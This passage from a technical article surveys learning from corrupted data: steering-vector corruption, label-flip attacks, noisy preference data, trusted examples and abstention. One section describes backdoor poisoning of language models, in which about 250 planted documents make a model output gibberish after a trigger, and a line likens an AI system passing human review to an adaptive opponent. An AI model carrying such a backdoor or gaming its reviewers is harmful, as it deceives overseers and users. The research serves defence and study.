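Replacing pairs with random strings of characters had little effect. Swapping the two responses within a pair noticeably weakened steering once more than 20% of pairs were swapped. Replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour was the most harmful corruption. It weakened the intended behaviour and could also introduce the other one.

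Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Let v be the correct steering vector. If a random fraction η of the pairs is swapped, the average becomes

(1 − η)v − ηv = (1 − 2η)v.

If a fraction η of the pairs are flipped, the steering vector v keeps its direction but shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, just as the differences between rules do under random label flips. At η = 0.4 it has a fifth of its proper length, and an engineer can undo nearly all the damage by increasing the strength of steering afterwards. If the corrupted pairs instead show another behaviour with steering vector w, the average becomes (1 − η)v + ηw, which points in a different direction. For two equally long vectors with a correlation of −0.67, as for one pair of behaviours in the study, 40% corruption turns the result by about 42 degrees, which adjusting the strength can't correct.

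As a remedy, Anderson and colleagues replaced the ordinary mean with a robust one devised by Jasper Lee and Paul Valiant, which gives less weight to points far from the centre of the data. The robust mean had almost no effect on clean data. With up to 30% random text, the results were indistinguishable from those on clean pairs, and the method also removed most of the harm from swapped pairs and from opposed behaviours.

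The estimator was less reliable when the two behaviours were similar. In one case, examples of power-seeking had replaced some examples of wealth-seeking. The estimator gave more weight to the false examples than to the correct ones, and the resulting vector was closer to power-seeking than the unprotected one was. Outlier detection relies on bad examples lying far from good ones, but an adversary can choose bad examples that lie close to them.

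Several other robust estimators did hardly better than the ordinary mean, and some found no outliers at all. Anderson and colleagues suspect this is because the activations aren't normally distributed and have more dimensions than there are examples. Increasing the training set to about 8,000 pairs didn't solve the problem. A robustness guarantee may therefore offer little protection on data that violate its assumptions.

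The corrupted vectors also hardly changed the model's score on a short test of general knowledge. Moderate corruption leaves the intended behaviour largely intact too, so an engineer who checks only general knowledge and the intended behaviour could miss the extra behaviour.

### Random and targeted label flips at the same rate

The steering comparison involves errors of different kinds. A cleaner comparison changes the same number of labels in both cases and varies only which ones. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) does this on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. It changes 10% or 25% of the labels, either at random or on the images with the largest gradients, meaning those that would change a separately trained network the most.

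They compared three ways of training on the full dataset. Ordinary training shows the network every image equally often. Gradient-norm sampling shows it images with large gradients more often but gives each showing less weight, which is the most efficient choice if all labels are correct. Their method first trains three small networks, then more often shows images whose difficulty the three rank very differently. A mislabelled image tends to be among the hardest for all three, so the method shows it less often. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

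| Training method | No errors | 10% random | 10% targeted | 25% random | 25% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 87.8% | 86.6% | 77.7% | 74.9% |
| Gradient-norm sampling | 90.8% | 89.3% | 10.0% | 86.0% | 10.0% |
| Disagreement sampling | 92.5% | 90.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 84.5% |

Ordinary training performed about as well under targeted label flips as under random ones. Gradient-norm sampling did better than ordinary training under random flips but fell to chance under targeted ones. At the 25% rate, 83% of the images it showed the network were mislabelled. A designer who tested only random flips would have preferred gradient-norm sampling without seeing this failure.

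Random flips sometimes did more damage than targeted flips, which were not designed to exploit every method's weak point. Horváth and colleagues also tested pruning, which keeps only part of the dataset to save computing time. One popular rule keeps the images on which a partly trained network makes the largest errors. With 10% of the labels wrong and a quarter of the data kept, this rule gave 27.5% accuracy under random flips and 46.3% under targeted flips. A randomly chosen quarter gave about 82% in both cases. The rule probably did worse under random flips because they mislabeled many easy images, where the errors look largest, while targeted flips fell on images with large gradients, which were often hard to classify anyway.

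Pruning every image that looks suspicious can also lower accuracy, because many of those images are correct and informative. A rule called AUM keeps images that the network learns easily and consistently. With 25% targeted errors, only 0.1% of the images it kept were mislabelled, but accuracy was 79.7%. Horváth and colleagues' own pruning rule, which favours images of middling difficulty, kept a subset with 3.6% wrong labels and reached 85.9%. On clean data, AUM scored seven points lower than training on a random quarter of the images, while their rule scored 1.4 points lower.

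The ranking changed again with real human errors. On a version of the dataset in which people had mislabelled 40% of the images, AUM reached 76.9%, while the middling rule, which had done best against targeted flips, reached only 66.8%.

### Errors in preference data

Many AI systems learn from comparisons in which a person says which of two outputs is better. The same number of errors can do very different amounts of damage depending on whether they affect close comparisons or obvious ones.

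In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to move, using a reward learned from preference comparisons that contained errors. One kind of error was random and most likely when the two options were nearly equal. Another kind reversed the clearest comparisons in each batch. They measured each robot's performance as a fraction of that of a robot trained on the true reward.

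For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.79 as random errors became more frequent. Targeted errors, which reversed the clearest comparisons, gave scores of 0.94 at the lowest rate, 0.84 at the next and 0.09 at the highest. In a batch of 64 comparisons, these rates would mean 4, 8 and 16 reversals. The two kinds of error were not tested at matching rates, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much worse targeted errors are, but the score collapsed suddenly only under the targeted ones.

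The remedy adds a correction term to each comparison and penalises nonzero corrections, so most stay at zero. In ordinary training, each comparison influences the learned reward in proportion to how wrong it seems, so an absurd comparison has almost twice the influence of a doubtful one. The correction caps this influence at a fixed level. Huber's cut-off similarly stops a distant observation from counting for more than a moderately distant one.

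Bukharin and colleagues found that the method matched or beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 conditions, but it raised the score of 0.09 only to 0.21. Their theorem allows arbitrary errors, but it only guarantees that the learned reward approaches the true one when the number of wrong comparisons grows more slowly than the dataset. If an adversary chooses the errors and they make up a constant fraction of the data, the learned reward can stay biased however much data is added, as the median does.

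Random errors also matter for language models. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, by Kong, Xu and colleagues, reports that a model with seven billion parameters became steadily worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones as the share of randomly reversed preferences rose from 10% to 40%. Their method reverses comparisons in which the model assigns an unusually low probability to the supposedly better answer. This works if those comparisons are the mislabeled ones, but it would miss errors from an annotator whose mistakes match the model's.

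### A fixed number of poisoned documents

All these experiments measure corruption as a fraction, but a fraction poorly reflects how difficult some attacks on language models are.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models received more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, designed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

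The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the share of poisoned tokens fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

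Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the size used in the study, over 600 times the number needed. Under that assumption, larger models look safer because the attacker has to write more documents. If the number needed stays the same, more training data doesn't provide this protection. Souly and colleagues add that it may even help the attacker by offering more places to insert the documents.

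Why doesn't the clean data dilute the attack? When an adversary reverses some of the labels for a common bird, every correct photograph of that bird counts against him. Almost no ordinary text contains the trigger, so a larger supply of it contains hardly any examples of how to respond to the trigger correctly. (Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset whatever dilution remains.)

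A guarantee about average error doesn't rule out this kind of attack. If a classifier's training set had the same share of bad examples as the 13-billion-parameter model's, the limit of 2η would allow an error of about three in a million. The classifier could stay within that limit and still fail every time the trigger appeared, because the trigger is so rare in the clean distribution. The attack resembles the one on a single nest site, except that the attacker can produce the rare input whenever he likes.

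The result is compatible with the lethal dose conjecture, in which the number of bad examples needed grows with the size of the dataset, because the conjecture describes the best possible defence and Souly and colleagues tested standard training. The known defence that comes close to the conjectured limit trains separate models on different parts of the data and takes a majority vote. It would need at least 501 models to guarantee that 250 bad documents can't change the majority. If these shared the largest training set, each would get about half a billion tokens instead of 260 billion. Such models would be far less capable, so hardly any developer would use this defence.

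The practical danger remains uncertain for several reasons. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Producing gibberish and changing language are simple behaviours, and a more complex one may take more examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 to much larger systems is an extrapolation. Finally, the attacker has to act first, so developers can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. The guarantees for learning algorithms don't account for this.

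A fraction is still a sensible measure of accidental errors. If 2% of an annotator's labels are wrong, twice as many labels will contain about twice as many errors. An attacker's limit is more often the number of documents he can write or accounts he can control, which doesn't grow when a developer collects more text. A dataset exposed to both therefore needs a corruption budget set as a fraction for accidental errors and another set as a count for the attacker's contributions.

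### Correct labels that mislead

Worst-case protection usually guards against false data, but the adversary studied by Larsen and colleagues can ruin the one-inclusion graph algorithm by adding only correctly labelled examples to the training data.

Suppose a survey covers 200 nest sites, which appear equally often in the test, and a rare gull nests at none of them. The candidate rules are "no gull anywhere" and, for each site, "a gull at this site only". The learner has 100 summer photographs, all correctly labelled "no gull". Each site also has a winter photograph with the same correct label, but winter photographs never appear in the test.

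To label a photograph of a new site, the algorithm lists every way the candidate rules could label the sample and the new photograph together. It then finds all pairs of labellings that differ on exactly one photograph. It picks one labelling from each pair, keeping the largest number of times any labelling is rejected as low as possible. On clean data, "no gull anywhere" is paired with about 60 alternatives, one for each site that appears once in the sample and one for the new site. The algorithm rejects it in at most one of these pairs, so it almost always gives the right answer.

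The adversary now adds the winter photograph of every site in the sample. A rule that puts the gull at one of those sites disagrees with "no gull anywhere" on two photographs instead of one, so the pair no longer counts. Only the pair for the new site is left. Either decision on that pair counts once against one labelling, which gives the algorithm no basis for favouring the true one, so it in effect chooses at random. At least half of the sites are missing from the sample, so the error is at least 1/4.

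The other known optimal algorithms train several rules on different parts of the sample and take a majority vote. Added examples harm them much less. A few can raise their error from order d/n to order d ln(n/d)/n, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of clean examples. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the logarithmic factor is about 7.

A learner that picks any candidate rule that fits the whole sample keeps its usual guarantee, which is also on the order of d ln(n/d)/n. This follows from uniform convergence. If the n clean examples are independent and n is large enough, then with high probability every candidate rule that fits them is accurate. The adversary's additions can affect which of these rules the learner picks, but they can't make it pick a rule that fails on the clean examples. The one-inclusion graph algorithm has no such guarantee for all rules at once. Its proof relies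 on the test photograph being interchangeable with the training photographs, and the adversary's choice of additions means it no longer is.

This protection increases the error by at most the logarithmic factor. Larsen and colleagues don't know whether another learner can avoid that increase and achieve error of order d/n against this adversary. If the adversary must choose the additions without seeing the clean sample, the one-inclusion graph algorithm's error is again at most d/(n + 1). Subsampling is a general way to turn an adaptive adversary into an oblivious one, but it doesn't help here because it requires far more extra data than would be needed to offset the logarithmic factor.

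Worst-case protection can matter even without an attacker. Engineers often look at a dataset and add examples where it seems to have too few. Even if every added example is correct, the additions depend on the original sample, so a guarantee that assumes independent data no longer applies.

### When protection is worth its price

If the possible corruptions and their probabilities are known, expected robustness is enough to choose a training method. On CIFAR-10, disagreement sampling is 1.2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training when there are no errors in the training data, and 9.6 points more accurate when there are 25% targeted errors. If these are the only two possibilities, disagreement sampling has the higher expected accuracy when the probability of the errors is above about 11%. If the possibilities are instead no errors and 10% random errors, the gain is 2.6 points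 and the threshold is about 32%.

But the probability may depend on the defence, so the first question is whether anyone gains from the errors. Nobody gains when a faulty labelling program makes them. Annotators paid by the label gain from working quickly, which makes errors more common but gives them no reason to target the rule the learner is trying to find. A spammer gains from particular errors and will look for those that harm the filter most.

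Motive matters more when whoever corrupts the data can adapt. A prior estimated from last year's errors may predict a labelling program's errors well, since the program doesn't change when the learner does. Spammers change their messages when a filter begins to catch them, so last year's frequencies describe their response to last year's filter. If a defence works well enough that attackers give up, the records will contain no attacks, and someone may conclude that the defence is unnecessary. When an opponent can respond, it is safer to assume he will do the most damage he can. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that earns rewards by passing human review.

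Errors made without a motive can still be systematic, as the survey's annotators illustrate. But those annotators would not have changed their belief to defeat a new learner, so designers can choose a limited set of plausible misconceptions and require the learner to perform well under each one. This is less demanding than protecting against every pattern of 400 errors, but it fails if the real misconception is missing from the set.

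A rare failure can do more harm than many ordinary mistakes combined. Suppose protection lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.2 points, which adds 12,000 ordinary mistakes over a million uses. In a bird survey, those mistakes could easily outweigh the benefit of protection. But if the protection guards against a single failure as harmful as a million ordinary mistakes, it is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of that failure over those uses by more than 1.2 percentage points. Average accuracy doesn't reveal such a failure beforehand, so a developer who worries about triggers has to test for them separately.

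The tradeoff also depends on the corruption rate. At 1%, a worst-case guarantee is strong, and the designer often gives up little to get it. At 40%, the guarantee is hardly better than guessing, and designers who insist on it give up most of what they could learn from the data if the errors were random. If they can't rule out an adaptive opponent at that rate, they need information that the opponent can't alter.

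## Trusted examples, several answers and abstention

Designers may need only a little information that an opponent can't alter. For example, an expert's labels for ten photographs can be enough to choose between two rules that a thousand untrusted labels support equally well. Designers can also let the learner return several answers or decline to answer. None of these methods needs a prior over corruptions, but each needs some other assumption, such as a minimum share of good data.

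### Several answers, one of them good

Suppose the survey records the weights of eiders, and only a fraction α of the entries are real. Charikar and colleagues assume nothing about the rest. If half the entries are a shifted copy of the real ones, a list-decodable learner returns the average of each half, since either half could be the real one.

An adversary who supplies most of the data still can't make every answer on the list arbitrarily wrong. Suppose 60% of the entries are false, and the real weights have a mean of 2.1 kilograms and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the false entries are all near 5 kilograms, they raise the overall average to 3.84, but they also form a separate cluster, which only adds a second answer to the list. If they are near 2.3 kilograms, they are hard to separate from the real ones, but the overall average is then 2.22, only 0.12 too high.

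Clusters are harder to find when each data point consists of many numbers. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm gives every point its own estimate of the mean and requires all the estimates to lie within a small ellipsoid. Bad points can then affect the good points' estimates only by changing the ellipsoid's shape. Bad points that change the shape a lot stand out as outliers, and the algorithm removes them. It then groups the remaining estimates and returns one candidate mean for each group.

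If the real data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the list has on the order of 1/α candidates. With high probability, the distance from the best candidate to the true mean is at most on the order of

σ√(log(2/α)/α).

This requires at least d/α data points in d dimensions. When α is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives a much faster algorithm with error on the order of σ/√α, the best possible up to a constant factor.

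Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, explain why the error grows as α shrinks. Earlier methods find a group of points that overlaps with the real data, but they can't distinguish the whole real distribution from a small part of it. The mean of a selected tenth of a distribution can lie three standard deviations from the overall mean. Even in a normal distribution, the highest tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the overall mean.

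Chen and colleagues show that a longer list can reduce the error. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, an error of ε requires a list of length

L = exp(c log²(1/α)/ε²),

where c stands for a constant that they do not determine exactly. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it grows very quickly as ε shrinks. With α = 1/4 and c set to 1, an error of 1 takes about 7 candidates, an error of 0.5 about 2,200, and an error of 0.1 about 10⁸³.

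Returning a short list of answers works better for estimating averages than for learning linear classifiers. For linear classifiers, Charikar and colleagues' general bound is no better than the result of ignoring the data and giving both labels equal probability. When there are only two labels, an adversary who supplies half of the labels in the data can make every candidate rule fit equally well, so no short list is sure to contain a good rule.

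### Choosing from the list

Charikar and colleagues use the term semi-verified learning for learning from a large untrusted dataset and a few trusted examples drawn from the clean distribution. If the untrusted data narrow the possibilities to m candidates, on the order of log m trusted examples are enough to choose among them.

Suppose two candidate classifiers disagree on 30% of inputs, and one of them is correct. A single trusted example from that 30% shows which one is correct. The probability that none of ten random trusted examples comes from that 30% is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

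If one of m candidates is correct and each of the others is wrong on at least 30% of inputs, the probability that at least one wrong candidate fits all k trusted examples is at most (m − 1) × 0.7ᵏ. To bring this bound below 1%, a designer needs 13 examples for two candidates, 33 for a thousand and 52 for a million. If two candidates disagree on only 1% of inputs, choosing between them with the same confidence takes 459 examples, but the wrong choice then lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

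Because so few trusted examples are needed, each one can be expensive. A genetic test that costs too much for 1,000 birds may be affordable for ten. The designers can save more by testing a bird whose sex two candidate rules predict differently, since the result decides between them. Balcan and colleagues use a similar idea to limit how many labels a learner requests, requesting them only where the rules still under consideration disagree. The designers should still test some birds at random, because the candidates may all be wrong about the same birds.

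The trusted examples could also be enough without the untrusted data, since 52 of them can pick the correct rule from a million. The untrusted data help only by shortening the list of candidates. Estimating the mean of a normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions to within 0.5 takes about 4,000 trusted points alone. With Chen and colleagues' list, it takes on the order of log L/ε² trusted points, or about 31 when α = 1/4 and the constants are 1. But their algorithm needs more than e^L untrusted points, a number with over 900 digits in this example, so the result shows what is possible in principle but is not a practical method.

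One can also turn a method that needs k trusted examples into one that returns a list of answers, by running it on many random groups of k untrusted examples. If half the untrusted examples are good, a random group of ten is all good about once in 1,024 draws, so a learner that tries several thousand groups will almost certainly include one that is. In general, the list has on the order of (1/α)ᵏ entries, where α is the fraction of untrusted examples that are good.

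### When each annotator labels several items

If we know which labels came from the same person, we can learn from a much smaller share of good annotators. In Meister and Valiant's *A Data Prism* (2017), each annotator labels a random set of r items, and a fraction α of the annotators are good. The others may give any labels and may coordinate.

Suppose each annotator labels two photographs, and there are four possible combinations of answers for any pair. If more than a quarter of the annotators are always right, and enough annotators label each pair, the correct combination makes up more than a quarter of the answers for that pair. At least one of the other three combinations must then make up less than a quarter, so the learner can rule it out.

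With r photographs per annotator there are 2ʳ combinations, so the good annotators need to make up more than 1/2ʳ of the total. For r = 10, that is one in 1,024. If good annotators make independent errors with probability p, the threshold is

α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ,

which for p = 0.1 and r = 10 is one in 357. At the threshold itself, the bad annotators can make every combination equally common, and the data then contain no information.

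Ruling out one combination of labels for every pair leaves few possible labelings that are very different from each other. If all the birds are male and the only combinations left for each pair are "both male" and "both female", the learner can infer that the birds are all the same sex, and one trusted label is enough to tell which. Meister and Valiant prove that if the learner receives the true labels of a random subset of the items, the number of trusted labels it needs to get all but a fraction ε of the items right doesn't grow with the number of items.

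This could make use of the labels from the annotator who recognised phalaropes, which Dawid and Skene's method ignored because nine others disagreed with her. If one annotator in ten has her knowledge, four photographs per annotator are enough, because the threshold is then one in 16. However, n photographs require on the order of nʳ annotators, or about a trillion people for 1,000 photographs and r = 4.

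### Estimating flip rates from trusted examples

Trusted examples can also be used to estimate the flip rates that corrupted labels alone do not determine. The simplest method is to count the labelling errors. If an expert identifies 100 males and the annotators labelled 40 of them "female", the estimated flip rate for males is 40%, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) make better use of a small trusted set. They first train a network on the untrusted data to predict the probability of each corrupted label. They then average its predictions over the trusted images of each class, and each average gives one row of the matrix of flip rates. They train a second network and multiply its predictions by this matrix before comparing them with the untrusted labels. The second network can therefore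 predict the true labels while the multiplied predictions match the corrupted ones. It also trains on the trusted images, without the matrix.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images trusted. The table gives error rates on clean test images, averaged over corruption strengths from 0 to 100%. Uniform noise replaces some labels with random ones, and flip noise changes some of the labels in each class to one particular wrong class.

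| Method | Uniform noise | Flip noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted images only | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| All images, no correction | 31.9% | 53.3% |
| Flip rates estimated without trusted images | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Flip rates from the first network's best guesses on trusted images | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Flip rates from the first network's average probabilities on trusted images | 9.0% | 6.6% |

For uniform noise, using the trusted images was hardly better than the best method without them. They helped most with flip noise, where a wrong label can become more common than the right one. Counting the first network's best guesses worked poorly under uniform noise, probably because those guesses are often the true label even when many training labels are wrong, so the counts underestimate the noise.

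The method assumes that the flip rates depend only on the class. Suppose the survey has 100 trusted photographs, 60 of eiders and 40 of phalaropes, with equal numbers of each sex. The annotators who believe bright birds are male have mislabelled all 40 phalaropes, so the estimated flip rate is 40% for both sexes. The plumage rule still fits the untrusted labels best after correction, because correcting for equal rates doesn't change which rule fits best. A designer who estimates the rates separately for each species will find 0% for eiders and 100% for phalaropes and can correct every label, but first has to notice that species matters.

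### Answering only where the answer is certain

Balcan and colleagues' learner needs no trusted examples. With each label, it reports the corruption rate up to which that label is guaranteed to be correct. If the designers state a corruption budget η, the learner abstains wherever this rate is below η.

The survey's mistaken annotators got 40% of their labels wrong. With a stated budget of 40%, both the plumage rule and the correct rule remain possible, so the learner labels every eider correctly and abstains on every phalarope. With a stated budget of 39%, the learner rules out the correct rule and gives every phalarope a wrong label that it marks as guaranteed correct. The guarantee is valid only if the budget is at least the fraction of labels that are wrong, and the learner can't determine that fraction from the labels.

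The learner can use any program that finds best-fitting rules to find the best one that gives a new photograph a particular label. It adds enough copies of the photograph with that label to the training data that the best-fitting rule has to label the photograph that way. The learner must fit the data again for every new photograph, which is usually impractical for a large model.

Abstention can also cost a lot of coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer. Balcan and colleagues calculate it for linear rules in d dimensions when the inputs are spread evenly over a ball. The learner answers at least a fraction

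1 − π√d(2η + ε)

of the time, where ε allows for the limited sample. With 1% of the data corrupt, ε = 0.1% and nine dimensions, coverage is at least 80%. In 100 dimensions the bound falls to 34%, and from 230 dimensions it guarantees nothing. Raising the corruption rate to 5% in nine dimensions lowers it to 5%.

At a corruption rate of 1%, a learner that always answers with the best-fitting rule is wrong on at most about 2% of inputs. In nine dimensions, the abstaining learner may leave 20% of inputs unanswered to avoid those mistakes, because it can't tell which inputs they fall on and must abstain wherever one is possible. An opponent who stays within the corruption budget can't make it give a wrong answer, but he may be able to make it abstain on an input of his choice.

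An attacker who targets a single input can do more harm when the learner cannot abstain. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, cite a result that if one of the candidate rules is correct, the best achievable error in this case is on the order of dη, where d is the VC dimension. For the 1,000 nest sites, d is 1,000 and the attack on a single site alters 0.05% of the data, so dη is 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss.

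If inputs that look the same can have different correct labels, a learner that always answers also needs to randomize. Suppose half the birds that look a certain way are male, and the learner predicts the sex of the next one from the majority of 10,000 labels. An attacker who knows that bird's sex can almost always make the majority wrong by changing 1.5% of the labels. The learner is then nearly always wrong, while a coin flip would be right half the time. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a randomized learner can keep its error within about √(dη) of the best candidate rule's error, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better. In this setting, Balcan and colleagues' abstaining learner can make a confident mistake, but only where every candidate rule with low error on the clean data makes the same mistake.

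Abstention is least useful for flexible models. A large neural network can fit all the training labels and still give either answer to almost any new photograph, so it would have to abstain on nearly all of them. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) solves this by adding a limit on how complex the correct rule may be. Its learner guarantees that an answer is correct if at most b training examples are corrupt and the correct rule's complexity is below a stated level.

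For example, suppose a rule predicts sex from bill length, and its complexity is the number of times its answer changes as the bill gets longer. In the training data, all birds with bills under 50 millimetres are female and the rest are male. A new bird has a bill of 45 millimetres, and more than b of the training females have shorter bills and more than b have longer ones. A rule that calls the new bird male without contradicting more than b labels has to change its answer at least three times, so "female" is certain if the correct rule changes its answer at most twice. Although this limit is an assumption about birds rather than annotators, the designers still have to justify it without using the corrupted labels.

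### When nobody can label the questions that matter

The calculation with ten trusted examples assumes that they come from the clean distribution. In practice, people often supply trusted labels for the questions they find easy. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 30% of all inputs but on only 1% of the easy ones. The probability that they agree on all ten easy examples is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the survey's expert can identify only eiders, even ten thousand of her labels won't distinguish the plumage rule from the correct one.

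Any process that keeps only labels reviewers can verify has this problem. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research by AI agents may contain arguments that people cannot evaluate and errors unlike the ones people make. A trusted set that leaves out such work gives no evidence about how often that work is wrong.

Trusted labels for easy questions might still be enough if learning generalizes from easy questions to hard ones. Weak-to-strong generalization similarly requires students to avoid repeating their teachers' mistakes. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes conflicting evidence. Some experiments found that training on easy examples worked almost as well on hard test questions as training on hard ones, while others found that the hardest examples gave the largest gains and easy ones gave very little. All such experiments need correct answers to the hard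 questions to measure success, so they provide less evidence about questions that nobody can answer, where people's errors may also be of a different kind.

Another approach is to elicit answers from a language model without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task at which models are much better than people. The labels from five human annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions. The elicitation method, however, can find only concepts already prominent in the model. It failed when the hidden criterion for a good poem was that it contained the word "sun", because nothing in the model's training connected that preference with quality, though a few trusted comparisons could have revealed the criterion.

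A learner can produce a list of answers without trusted labels, but choosing among them requires some. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) considers training several predictors without labels in the hope that at least one is correct. It also warns that other features, including what people believe, may be more prominent in a model than truth. One predictor might then report the annotators' misconception and another the birds' actual sex. Both would agree on eiders, so trusted eider labels couldn't show which to use for phalaropes. The list also isn't guaranteed to contain the correct answer. Charikar and colleagues' theorems require a minimum share of good data, and none of the phalarope labels are good. The correct rule stays on the survey's list only because the learner had just two candidates, which tie the answer for phalaropes to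 the answer for eiders.

Someone who can't choose from the list can still act where all its entries agree and abstain everywhere else. In the survey, this gives correct answers for eiders and none for phalaropes. A learner could answer 80% of all questions and still answer none of the ones its designers needed help with. The learner abstains on phalaropes only if the corruption budget is large enough. If the designers estimate the budget from the expert's eider labels, they will find no errors and set it close to zero, and the learner will then certify the wrong sex for every phalarope.
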